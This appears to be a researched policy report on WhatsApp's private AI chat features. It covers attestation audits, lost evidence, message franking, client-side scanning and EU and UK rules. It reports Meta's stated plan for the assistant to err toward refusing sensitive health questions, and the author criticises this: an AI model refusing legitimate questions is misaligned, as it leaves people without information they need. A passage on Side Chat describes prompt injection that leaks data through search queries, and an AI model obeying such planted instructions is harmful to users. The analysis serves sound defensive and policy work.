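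| A relay run by an outside company, Fastly, removes her network address | Where she is connecting from | Blocking an address, or spotting many abusers behind one address |
| Her phone checks the server's software against a public log kept by Cloudflare | Her messages, if Meta tries to swap in software that copies them | Secretly adding a monitoring tool, even for a single suspect |
| Her phone encrypts the question for one sealed environment | The question on its way there | Scanning the text on any other server |
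| The model reads the question and answers it inside the sealed environment | The question and answer while the model works | Review by staff, or an alert to them |
| The environment keeps nothing after the session | Everything she asked before | Looking at her history, hearing an appeal or collecting evidence |

The credential does the most to change monitoring. Meta gives it to an account it can identify, yet can't recognise it when the phone uses it later. Systems of this kind usually work as follows:

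1. The phone picks a random token *t*, converts it to a value *H*(*t*), and disguises that value by raising it to a random power *r*. It sends Meta *H*(*t*)ʳ.
2. Meta checks the account, raises what it received to its own secret power *k*, and sends back *H*(*t*)ʳᵏ.
3. The phone reverses its own power, which leaves *H*(*t*)ᵏ.
4. Later, through the relay, the phone presents *t* and *H*(*t*)ᵏ. Meta raises *H*(*t*) to the power *k* itself and sees that the results match.

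Only Meta knows *k*, so the match proves that Meta approved the phone. But Meta saw only the disguised value in the second step, and any token could have produced it with a suitable *r*. Meta therefore can't tell which account the token came from.

Meta says each credential works a finite number of times, which limits how many requests a phone can send before it needs another. This limit doesn't help against the loan fraudster who spreads his requests over several days. Meta can tell that each request came from a real copy of WhatsApp, but can't trace the requests to his account or read them. The software inside the sealed environment can read them, but only one session at a time. Even if it refuses him fifty times, it will have no record of those refusals when he returns the next day.

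Within a session, the model has more context. The server stores no history, so the phone sends the conversation so far with every request. If the woman mentions her despair and then asks about paracetamol in the same session, the model can connect the two.

Through the relay, Fastly sees the user's network address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address. But for some features, later messages go straight to Meta's servers, and Meta may then see the address. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that auditors raised another weakness, in which someone might match anonymous tokens to users by the timing of requests. If an account collected a token at 11:02 and a phone used a token seconds later, Meta could guess that both belonged to the same person, though it still wouldn't know what that person had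 asked.

Web searches are the main exception to the text's secrecy. When the model needs current information, it can send up to five search queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. These leave the sealed environment in readable form and go through Meta to a search engine. Users can turn searching off. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, so one such as "paracetamol overdose symptoms age 14" could show Meta that somebody may need help without giving it any way to find that person.

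### Incognito Chat and Side Chat

Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and its separate Meta AI app. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody but the user, not even Meta, can read the conversations, and that they disappear by default. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context.

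At launch, users had to confirm their age and could only type questions and receive text. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the assistant would first steer someone who raised a harmful topic towards useful information, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop responding (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

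These safeguards depend on software making the right decision during the conversation, because no reviewer can correct it afterwards. Cathcart said the assistant would err on the side of refusing, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot*. That is understandable, but asking how much paracetamol is dangerous is a sensitive health question that might also precede an overdose, and a flat refusal could leave the person without the warning she needs.

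Short sessions probably help the safeguards somewhat, since models tend to become less reliable in long conversations. They also suit people who share a phone. If Nasrin asked about a missed period in an Incognito Chat and closed it, her son wouldn't find the question in the chat list, and the assistant wouldn't later mention her pregnancy when he asked about ibuprofen. But if she had written on Sunday that she saw no point in going on, the model wouldn't have access to that message when she started a new chat on Monday.

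Cathcart said that Meta was developing image and voice support and might later let people save some history through Private Processing, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately*. Images would create a harder problem than text. Software inside the sealed environment could compare pictures with known images of child abuse and refuse to process any that match, but under the present design Meta wouldn't learn of the match, so it couldn't report the sender.

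Side Chat, which Meta announced at the same time, lets a user ask Meta AI about a conversation with other people. Swiping left in a chat or tapping "Ask privately" opens a separate panel where Meta AI can use messages from that chat. Mentioning Meta AI in the chat itself is less private, because everyone there sees the exchange and it doesn't go through Private Processing. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* reports that Side Chat doesn't work in chats with disappearing messages or Advanced Chat Privacy, the setting that blocks AI features.

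Side Chat also gives the model text that someone other than the user wrote. A malicious contact could send a message containing instructions for the model, an attack called prompt injection. Meta's white paper argues that such an attack can't expose data because features on Private Processing don't share it with anyone else. That seems too confident, because the model can send search queries, and search is on by default in Side Chat. Five queries of 100 characters could hold an address and a diagnosis. The attacker wouldn't normally see the queries, but Meta and the search engine would. The white paper also gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

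Both features have reached users slowly. TechRepublic noted that on 19 August Meta's launch page still described Incognito Chat as rolling out "over the coming months". In June, Side Chat was available to very few people, and WhatsApp had set no date for a full release. It was still in testing in July. It is unclear how widely either feature was available by December 2026.

### The dispute over lost evidence

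Cathcart defends Incognito Chat on the grounds that people want answers about their health, money and relationships without giving the details to an AI company. As he put it, "it doesn't always feel like you should have to share the information". His argument is strongest where a record could endanger someone. For example, a woman planning to leave a violent husband has good reason to keep her questions off a shared phone or a server.

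Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, agrees that questions to an AI should remain private, but he told the BBC he worries that nobody could hold Meta accountable for the assistant's answers. If a conversation contributed to someone's death, neither the family nor Meta could retrieve it.

Families have relied on such records. Relatives of Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot, found the conversation in his Messenger inbox. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone, and their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quotes many of them. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google also quotes a chatbot's conversations with her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died in 2024.

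Without a record of the conversation, a family may not even learn that a relative who died had been talking to a chatbot. Incognito Chat removes the copy on the phone as well as the one on the server, so relatives could find the conversation only if the user had copied it or taken screenshots. A record doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the death, and the company can also use it to defend itself.

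Rival companies retain more from their temporary chats. In 2025, OpenAI could keep ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google kept Gemini's for up to 72 hours. Either period gives the company some time to investigate a dangerous exchange, and it also allows courts to order that the chats be preserved. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing copyright cases in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary ones. The order stayed in force for several months.

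When Mark Zuckerberg announced Incognito Chat, he said that logs from other companies' disappearing chats often stayed on their servers "for many months". That overstates the usual periods at OpenAI and Google, but the New York order shows that a company can be unable to delete logs as promised, even if it intends to. Meta should have no text to hand over from Incognito Chat, but The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* pointed out in May that no court had yet tested the system with a subpoena.

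*The Blind Spot Is the Point*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Meta was right to accept the loss of human review and the difficulty of using these chats for personalised advertising. It predicts that critics will press Meta for broader monitoring powers and recommends that other AI companies copy the design instead.

Its argument is convincing about advertising but less so about safety. When Meta gives up advertising revenue, the loss is its own, but when a dangerous answer goes unnoticed, the user and her family are the ones harmed. The stronger reply to Woodward is that some people wouldn't ask at all if they thought a company might read the question. Nobody has published figures on how many such people there are or how often Meta AI gives them a harmful answer, and the second figure is especially hard to obtain because Meta can't read the conversations.

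### Checking that Meta cannot read the chats

The case for giving up monitoring is much weaker if Meta can still read the conversations. The user can't inspect the server, so her phone checks the software running on it. When the server starts, its AMD processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key tied to that chip. The phone checks the signature and confirms that Cloudflare has logged the software. If Meta loaded a version that saved messages, the fingerprint would change, and the phone should refuse to connect unless Meta had put the new version in the log, where outsiders could discover it.

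This protects users only if the fingerprint covers everything that can change how the software behaves, which it did not do before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by Trail of Bits, a security company that Meta had hired, which found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the server read a settings file after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A Meta insider could have added a line to the file that loaded malicious code and sent every message to another server, and phones would still have accepted the fingerprint as valid.

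Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into one sealed environment copy its signed fingerprint and keys, then use them indefinitely. The attacker could then have run a fake server anywhere that phones would accept as a secure Meta machine. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone's connection in each signed report, so an old report no longer works. It also restricted what the settings file could contain.

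Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of which the auditors at Trail of Bits rated as low severity or informational. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta had built the system, not from the basic idea.

A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 reviewing the service that summarises messages (*Public Report*, 2025). Neither audit tested Incognito Chat, which didn't exist yet and, according to Quartz (2026), uses a larger model than the earlier features. WABetaInfo wrote that the audits had confirmed strong privacy and security standards, which is more generous than the list of flaws supports. *Writing Help*, from the German technology site heise online, was more accurate in reporting serious early gaps and a continuing need for trust.

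Outside researchers can do some checking of their own. Meta has promised to give eligible researchers the programs that run in the sealed environments, although it may delay some security fixes for about 90 days. Ideally, researchers could rebuild the software from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Trail of Bits rated the lack of such reproducible builds a severe problem and said in April 2026 that fully achieving them was still difficult.

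Meta keeps the AI models and their system prompts private and logs only their fingerprints, so a researcher can check that a prompt hasn't changed but can't read it. After the discovery of hidden instructions in WhatsApp's support pages, people might reasonably want to know what instructions the prompt contains for when someone mentions suicide.

In May 2026, an examination by the security firm Secorizon raised questions about the public log too. The log is divided into namespaces, which hold different parts of the system. Each has an epoch, a counter that rises by one each time Cloudflare signs a new entry. Secorizon reported that of the 40 namespaces it examined, 30 were still at their initial epoch and 10 hadn't been started. Meta's white paper says the company releases a new base image for the sealed environments about once a week, and that signatures on its list of withdrawn software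 expire after 24 hours, so the counters for those two namespaces should rise steadily while the system is running.

Secorizon's result suggests that, at the time, outsiders couldn't use the log as Meta had described. TechRepublic stresses that the result doesn't show that Meta read anyone's messages. It also doesn't show that phones accepted unlogged software, and the sections Secorizon examined might not have been the ones in active use. Still, a public record does little to justify trust if nobody can follow it. Barczentewicz, who strongly supports the design, also calls its public verification "still partial" in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*.

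Users also have to trust Cloudflare to preserve the log's history accurately. According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, this is a simple log kept by another company. It lacks the Merkle tree used in some transparency logs, a structure of linked fingerprints that lets outsiders detect whether anyone has altered an old entry.

The hardware's protections can also fail. Researchers have published ways to extract keys from older versions of AMD's security firmware, as well as physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. AMD doesn't promise to stop some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as which parts of the processor's memory a program has been using. According to the white paper, data in the graphics processor's own memory isn't encrypted, and neither is the link between graphics processors. Meta considers both hard to intercept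 because they are fast and the memory is inside the chip package.

Physical attacks are a bigger concern here than in most data centres because Meta, the company users want to keep out, owns the machines. Anonymous routing helps, since an insider who opened one server couldn't choose whose messages it received, but the insider might still obtain some people's conversations.

Users also have to trust the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, because it performs the checks. A malicious update could skip them or send a second copy of the text elsewhere. WhatsApp's ordinary end-to-end encryption already requires users to trust the app, and Private Processing requires them to trust other things as well.

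### Safeguards Meta already uses

Some safeguards can run inside the sealed environment without revealing anything to Meta. The model can refuse, and separate classifiers can check what the user writes. Meta has designed the system so that the company can't infer a classifier's result, even from the amount of data passing between the programs. So a classifier could change the answer to the paracetamol question, but it couldn't alert a reviewer to the conversation.

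The software also loads an "integrity database" and what Meta calls "integrity rules", which set thresholds for checks. At Meta, "integrity" usually refers to work against harmful content and abuse. The white paper doesn't explain what these rules look for or how well they work, so their existence is only weak evidence that they protect users.

Meta can apply other checks before a conversation becomes anonymous. It knows which account is requesting a credential, so it could refuse banned accounts or hide Incognito Chat from teenagers. The app's age confirmation also comes before the chat begins. These checks would not stop a teenager from using a parent's phone to access the chat.

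WhatsApp users can also turn on a setting that lets them create a report, on their phone, of what they have sent to Private Processing. The report can include the request, the answer and technical proof of which software handled them, but it omits messages that are no longer available. If the same rule applies to Incognito Chat, a report made after the session is closed may contain none of the conversation and so be of little use to a family looking for evidence.

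### Safeguards Meta could add

Meta's white paper describes no special crisis messages, but the system could support them without weakening its privacy. A classifier could include a hidden marker in its encrypted reply that prompts the phone to show a helpline card. The reports list the country code of the user's number among the details of a request, so the software could use it to choose a national helpline. Meta designs the screen, so it could keep the card visible as the conversation continues.

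The phone could also offer to help the user write to someone she trusts. A button might open a chat with her sister and suggest a first sentence, which the user could edit and send with ordinary end-to-end encryption. Sending an alert automatically would be riskier because no reviewer could filter out false alarms first. In the earlier health service example, a classifier produced about 100 false alarms for every nine correct ones.

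Meta could collect noisy counts to learn whether its assistant was failing. The sealed environments would count the sessions in which a classifier detected suicidal thoughts, add a random number to the total, and release only the result. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what statistics reveal about individuals, provides a rule for choosing that number. If one person can change the count by at most *m*, drawing the number from a Laplace distribution with scale *m*/*ε* ensures that that person's use of the service changes the probability of any published total by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*.

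Suppose credentials limit each person to 20 sessions a day and Meta sets *ε* at 0.1. The noise then has a scale of 200, and the published total will typically be off by about 280. Meta would notice if the true number rose from 1,200 to 3,000 a day after it changed its model, but it would not notice a fault that harmed five people a day. Anyone looking at one day's total would learn very little about whether a particular woman was included, since her sessions could change the odds of any result by only about 11%. She would have less protection if she used the service every day, because each total would reveal a little more about her.

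Private Processing already sends Meta performance metrics, so this wouldn't require an entirely new channel, but Meta would have to relax its rule against revealing classifier results. California's SB 243 may give it a reason to do so. From July 2027, the law requires operators of companion chatbots to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. If the law covers Meta AI, Meta will need a way to count referrals it can't see.

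Meta can tell from counts that something has gone wrong, but to learn what the assistant said, it needs users to send it conversations. A "report" button could upload the current session after showing the user what she was about to share. Meta would need to check that she hadn't altered the text, and could do so by adapting message franking, a cryptographic method it introduced in Messenger in 2016 to verify reports of encrypted messages. Many harmful conversations would still go unreported, because people in a delusion or a crisis may not think the assistant's answers were harmful.

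Tracking repeated misuse is harder, but it may not require identifying anyone. Cryptographers have proposed anonymous credentials that a service can stop accepting after misuse without learning who holds them. Private Processing could use a similar system to shut out the fraudster after several serious violations. But a classifier could also shut out a nurse who asks about overdoses for her work, and she would have no stored conversation to support an appeal, so a temporary limit would be safer than a permanent ban.

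The hardest choice is how to handle threats to other people. The sealed environment could release a conversation to Meta's staff if a classifier found signs of an imminent attack, but this would sometimes expose people who were writing fiction or asking about the news. Meta would also have to give up its promise that nobody else can read these chats. Someone with a frightening but innocent question would have to guess whether it would stay private.

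## Moderation methods from encrypted messaging applied to assistants

For about a decade, messaging companies have policed conversations they can't read, and Private Processing creates the same problem for Meta's assistant. The companies ask users to report abuse and look for suspicious patterns in the traffic, and some proposals would also check messages on the phone itself. These methods were designed for chats between people, where one person may want protection from another. In a chat with an assistant, the user may have asked for the dangerous message and not want protection from it.

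### User reports

Someone who receives a threat on an encrypted app can tap a button that sends the platform a copy. This doesn't break the encryption, because a recipient can always show a message to someone else.

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) reports on a survey of companies whose online services have billions of users combined. User reports were the most widely used way of detecting abuse, though the companies' reporting tools didn't consistently cover the kinds of abuse users might encounter. For child sexual abuse images, the companies strongly agreed that automatic scanning was the most useful method. The survey records what companies do and what they find useful, so it doesn't show how much abuse each method misses.

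People who trade child abuse images don't report each other, which probably explains why companies prefer to scan for those images. Assistant users often have no reason to report harmful answers either. A fraudster who asks for a fake loan offer and gets a good one won't report it, and a woman who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may have wanted the number. Other users don't want the harm but can't see it. Nasrin, for instance, would have no reason to report the advice about salt that resulted from one misheard word.

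User reports still help with faults that people recognise and dislike, such as a wrong phone number, an insult or a sexual remark to a teenager. In a group chat, another member may also object to a reply that satisfied the person who asked for it.

Deployers can easily misread the number of user reports, because it can fall when an assistant becomes more dangerous. Suppose a hundred fraudsters ask an assistant for scam letters every month. While the model refuses, ten of them report it as broken. If an update then makes the model comply, all hundred get their letters and none of them files a report.

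WhatsApp's report button sends complaints to Meta, which can restrict the deployer's account but can't correct the assistant's instructions or model. A deployer should therefore offer its own way to report a reply, perhaps a button under answers about health.

The deployer could also have staff read a random sample of conversations, which doesn't depend on users noticing problems. If 1% of conversations contain a harmful reply, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 18%. Sampling intrudes on privacy more than reporting does because the people in the sample didn't choose to share anything, so the deployer should tell users about it and remove phone numbers before staff read the conversations.

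### Message franking

A platform that keeps no readable copy of a message can't tell whether the person reporting it made it up. Message franking solves this problem. In a simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The sender's phone picks a random one-time key *k* and computes a commitment *c* = *H*(*k*, *m*), a short code that depends on both the key and the message *m*.
2. It encrypts *m* and *k* together for the recipient and sends *c* alongside them.
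3. The platform can't work out the message from *c*. It computes a stamp *t* = *F*(*s*, *c*, sender, recipient, time) with a secret key *s* of its own, and passes everything on.
4. The recipient's phone decrypts *m* and *k* and computes *H*(*k*, *m*) itself. If the result differs from *c*, it throws the message away.
5. To report the message, the recipient reveals *m*, *k*, *c* and *t*. The platform repeats both calculations and accepts the report if they match.

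*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, describes the two guarantees this provides. Sender binding means a sender can't deliver a message that the recipient sees but can't report, because step 4 would reject it. Receiver binding means the recipient can't report a message the sender never sent, because finding another message and key that produce the same *c* is practically impossible. *Outside Looking In* (2022) adds that people who report an illegal picture can prove they received it and didn't send it.

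The details are easy to get wrong. *SoK* (2022), an earlier survey, describes an attack on Facebook's version that made reports of attachments fail. An attacker could create one encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another, so that Facebook saw only the harmless one. Facebook has since fixed this.

Suppose an assistant tells a user to take two more tablets and its deployer later denies that it did. If WhatsApp stamped the deployer's messages in this way, the user could settle only part of the dispute.

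| What the user claims | What a valid stamp would show |
|---|---|
| The deployer's account sent these words | Proved, to the platform's satisfaction |
| The provider's model wrote them | Nothing, because an employee or other software could have written or changed the reply |
| The deployer gave the model bad instructions | Nothing |
| She had said that she'd already taken eight | Proved only if her own phone committed to her messages too |
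| She left nothing out of the report | Nothing, if each stamp covers one message |

The last two rows matter more with an assistant than with a person. A threat is usually recognizable without the earlier messages, but "take two more" could be correct advice, dangerous advice, or a line in a story the user requested. Earlier methods verify only individual messages, while *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends verification to a conversation, which is close to essential for complaints about assistants.

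Franking messages between people weakens their deniability. Many encrypted apps offer deniability, which Knodel and colleagues define as the inability of anyone, even the recipient, to prove who wrote a message. The platform can verify who wrote a franked message, though outsiders who lack the platform's key still can't. People have good reasons to want deniability for an unguarded remark to a friend, but a company that gives health advice to the public has a much weaker claim to it.

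A deployer could therefore go further and digitally sign every reply, so that anyone could check it with a published key. For Meta AI, this would be better than franking, because Meta would be both the sender and the maker of the stamps. It could produce a valid stamp for any text, and a family suing Meta would have to trust the company about which replies were real. A signature would prevent Meta from disowning a real reply, though Meta could still sign false ones.

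In Private Processing, the sealed environment could commit to its reply, and Meta's ordinary servers could stamp the commitment without reading the reply. The phone would have to keep the reply and the key in case the user wanted to report it, which conflicts with a chat that disappears when closed. The app could offer to save this evidence before erasing the rest. A user with altered software could also insert an invented reply into the history the phone sends and get the model to build on it. Commitments covering the whole conversation would expose the insertion.

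### Metadata analysis

Platforms can use metadata to detect abuse without the user report that franking requires. An account that messages 800 strangers within hours of registering is probably sending spam, whatever the messages contain. In 2019, WhatsApp reported that it was banning about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three-quarters of them without a recent user report. These figures are old and come from the company, and they don't show how many bans were mistakes, but they suggest that traffic patterns reveal a lot of spam that recipients don't report.

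By the same measures, a legitimate assistant looks like a spammer, because it messages thousands of people at all hours and replies within seconds. The business API separates the two fairly well, because WhatsApp knows which accounts belong to businesses, and the 24-hour limit stops businesses from sending free text to strangers.

Metadata shows very little about the user. A question about a birthday cake and a question about paracetamol both appear as a short message followed by a longer one. Long sessions in the middle of the night are a poor signal of distress. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 100,000 users are in crisis, and 30% of them send more than 20 messages after midnight, compared with 3% of everyone else. An alert based on this pattern would flag 30 people in crisis and about 3,000 others, such as students, night-shift workers and new parents.

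A deployer has little need to guess from metadata, since it can read the conversation. Metadata is more useful for detecting what people do after the assistant has helped them. WhatsApp can see the fraudster send his loan offer to hundreds of farmers, even though it can't tell from the traffic that he had help writing it.

AI removes one of the clues, matching message lengths. Copies of the same message have about the same length even when encrypted, but an assistant can write a different version for each farmer. The fraudster still has to contact hundreds of people who don't know him, which is harder to disguise.

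### Client-side scanning

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it, so the platform doesn't need to break the encryption.

Apple announced the best-known plan for scanning photos on users' devices in August 2021. An iPhone would have compared photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Each upload would have carried an encrypted voucher recording the result. Apple could have opened the vouchers for matching photos only after an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then have checked the pictures before reporting the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The plan did not cover messages.

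Within two weeks, people outside Apple had extracted a version of the fingerprinting program and created unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple paused the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022.

Fourteen computer scientists set out the case against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Their main objections were these:

- Scanning everybody's phone amounts to bulk surveillance, even if each search happens locally.
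- A government could demand that the company add political images to the list, and the phone would search for them just as readily.
- Users can't inspect the list, because it consists of fingerprints of pictures that nobody may lawfully publish.
- Criminals can study a scanner that runs on their own phones, then alter pictures to evade it or plant innocent-looking ones that trigger it.

Child-protection organisations reply that nothing else finds these images in an encrypted chat between two people who both want them. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images. The foundation considers matching against known images effective and privacy-preserving, and points out that companies already use it. Victims also have an interest in stopping pictures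 of their abuse from circulating for years, even if the police can no longer catch the person who took them.

The child-protection argument is strong for matching known images, but weaker for software that guesses whether an unfamiliar picture or a conversation is abusive, because guesses produce many more false accusations. Both sides are partly right about the danger that scanning will expand to other material. The child-protection argument doesn't depend on searching for anything else, but the technology wouldn't prevent it.

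An assistant needs client-side scanning much less than an encrypted messaging app does, because the deployer receives images in readable form. If someone sends the assistant an abuse image, the deployer can check it on its own server against fingerprints of known images. Attackers can test the server by sending it pictures, but they can't reverse-engineer the matching software. The exception is an assistant that runs in a sealed environment, where a match can lead to a refusal but not a report.

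### Scam alerts on WhatsApp

A check that warns users is very different from one that reports them. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a reader who makes a similar distinction between Apple's Communication Safety feature, which tries to stop children from sending and receiving nude pictures, and the EU's plans, which aim to catch adults who share abuse images.

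WhatsApp began testing a warning of this kind in the summer of 2026. In *WhatsApp tests AI feature to warn users about scams*, Menon reported in August that the feature, Scam Alert, was optional and had reached only a limited number of people. When WhatsApp's AI detects signs of fraud in an active chat, it shows a banner. Users can block the contact, report the account or carry on, and can mark the chat as trusted if the warning was wrong. They can also share the last five messages to help improve the feature.

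Menon doesn't specify whether the AI runs on the phone, in Private Processing or on ordinary servers, and the banner would look the same in each case. If it runs on the phone, nobody else would learn anything unless the user chose to share it, but if it runs on an ordinary server, Meta would be reading encrypted messages from a person who may never have switched the feature on.

A similar check could make assistants safer. The phone holds the whole thread, including the message about despair that a deployer's 20-message limit cut off. A classifier on the phone could connect that message with the paracetamol question and show a helpline card that doesn't scroll away. The same classifier would work with any assistant, so each deployer wouldn't have to build its own.

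This idea has two problems. On a shared phone, a card about suicide could reveal one person's crisis to another, so the card should disappear when the chat closes. Meta would also be placing warnings over its competitors' answers. A competitor would reasonably ask whether Meta AI's answers triggered as many warnings, so Meta should have to publish the test results for Meta AI and the competing assistants.

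### When AI is compatible with end-to-end encryption

Where the AI runs is central to Knodel and colleagues' argument. Under their strict definition, encryption must also protect a summary of a message, a score for how likely it is to be a scam, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it mentions drugs. Sending any of these to the platform breaks the encryption guarantee, even if the text itself never leaves the phone.

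AI that runs on the phone can be compatible with encryption because the phone holds the readable text anyway. Ordinary AI servers are incompatible, though a sealed server may be acceptable. Training a shared model on messages is also incompatible because the finished model depends on those messages and answers questions from strangers.

Knodel and colleagues published their four recommendations in March 2025, before WhatsApp launched any feature on Private Processing. The table splits the recommendation on processing into its three parts and compares all of them with two ways of using AI in a chat with other people.

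| Recommendation | Features on Private Processing | Mentioning Meta AI in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't train shared models on encrypted content | Met, if the server keeps nothing, as Meta designed it | Depends on Meta's policy, since Meta receives readable text |
| Processing: use the device where possible | Not met | Not met |
| Processing: let nobody else see or use the content | Mostly met, apart from web searches | Not met for what a member shares |
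| Processing: use it only for that user's requests | Met by design | Depends on Meta's policy |
| Disclosure: don't promise encryption without qualification if outsiders use content by default | Met, because nobody outside should see it | Met, because a member has to call the assistant |
| Consent: leave AI off until people opt in | Partly met, because the user chooses but her contacts don't | Not met, because any member can call it unless someone has blocked it |

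Private Processing does well, provided that it works as Meta describes. Its clearest departure is that it runs on Meta's servers rather than on the phone. By early 2025, Apple and Samsung had launched AI features that could process encrypted messages on the device, so WhatsApp could probably summarise messages locally on recent phones. But many WhatsApp users have cheap phones that couldn't run a good model, and for them a sealed server may be the only private option. Meta could still process messages on phones that are powerful enough.

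Both are weakest on consent, because a group member who dislikes AI must either hope that nobody else in the group uses it or turn on Advanced Chat Privacy for everyone.

The researchers also argue that journalists and dissidents are safer on WhatsApp partly because billions of other people use it, so having the app reveals nothing about them. If AI features drove cautious people to a specialist app, installing that app could draw attention to them.

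### Whose letter is it?

A company that checks its own assistant's replies before sending them is reviewing messages it wrote, not intercepting someone else's, so privacy is not a good reason to let it send dangerous advice unread. Critics often compare scanning to a post office opening letters, but that comparison doesn't apply when the company doing the scanning is also the author.

A company may read questions that users address to it through its assistant, but people also use assistants like diaries. Someone might type out her fears at night to put them in order, and few people would accept a word processor that reported what they wrote. Incognito Chat fully adopts the view that an assistant is a private place to write.

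The diary comparison gives some reason to object to staff reading questions or passing them to the police, but hardly any reason to object to a classifier that only makes the assistant's answer safer, because a diary doesn't produce answers.

Messages from a user's friends or relatives are the difficult case. Suppose Nasrin asks for a summary of 60 unread messages from her sister, and in one of them the sister writes that she has taken some tablets. The sister wrote that message to Nasrin, so if the software alerts Meta, it discloses private correspondence, and every objection to client-side scanning applies, even though Nasrin asked for the summary.

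The software should put the line about the tablets at the top of the summary, since it tells Nasrin only what she was already entitled to read. Leaving the line out because the other 59 messages were about a wedding would be the worst failure.

A workable rule is that software reading other people's messages may warn the person who asked for its help, but may not tell anyone else. Otherwise, everyone's privacy would depend on whether any of their friends used AI. The rule would sometimes let a crime go unreported. For example, an assistant that summarised a chat about a planned assault could urge the user to call the police but couldn't call them itself.

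### European rules on scanning

Since May 2022, the EU has debated a European Commission proposal for a law against child sexual abuse online, which critics call "chat control". The original text would have allowed orders to scan encrypted chats on users' phones. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament rejected that part, and so did the member states after years of negotiation.

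Temporary EU rules allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2026, when the rules lapsed. In July the EU replaced them with a regulation that runs until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages on this basis.

The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Companies therefore can't use the exception to scan a message on the phone, either before encryption ("will be") or after decryption ("has been"). The exception covers traffic data as well as content, so the exclusion seems to apply to metadata too. Companies also can't use the exception to scan audio, and a person must confirm any newly discovered image before the company reports it.

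These rules concern communication services that connect people. They appear to leave a deployer free to check what users send to its own assistant, because the deployer is the recipient. The deployer must still follow the GDPR. A summary of a friend's encrypted messages is closer to what the exclusion protects.

The permanent law was still undecided in early December. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on scanning private chats. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, and to require a judge's approval. The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. By mid-November, at least nine countries wanted the scanning to also cover new images and attempts to groom children.

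Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages, but the exemption became less certain at the start of December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reported that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December.

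If the protection ends, a company could scan encrypted chats on people's phones without any government ordering it to. Software that already reads messages to summarise them would be a convenient place to add the scanner.

### British rules on chatbots and encrypted services

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on search services and on services that let users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots whose output users can share with other users on the service, and chatbots that search several websites. A private chatbot that did neither could fall outside most of the duties. In February 2026, the government said it would close this gap by making all AI chatbots follow the Act's rules on illegal content.

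Ofcom's codes of practice describe how companies can meet their duties. On 16 November 2026, the online safety minister put new versions before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) explains that they recommend matching known child abuse images, using software to detect new ones, and banning users who generate, share or upload such material. The word "generate" matters for AI because matching against known images can't catch one that a model has just created.

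The Act, as passed, doesn't let these codes recommend automatic scanning of private communications. It separately lets Ofcom order services, including encrypted ones, to use approved technology to look for child abuse images in private messages. In September 2023, ministers assured Parliament that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was technically feasible. *Bugs in Our Pockets* gives reasons to doubt that any scanner for encrypted messages could be both effective and safe.

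Meta AI in a WhatsApp group does not fit neatly into these rules. Other members see its replies, which suggests the duties on shared content apply, but the group is also a private conversation. Meta could check the replies for illegal content without scanning what the members write to one another, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to.

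## What studies of misinformation on messaging apps imply for AI answers

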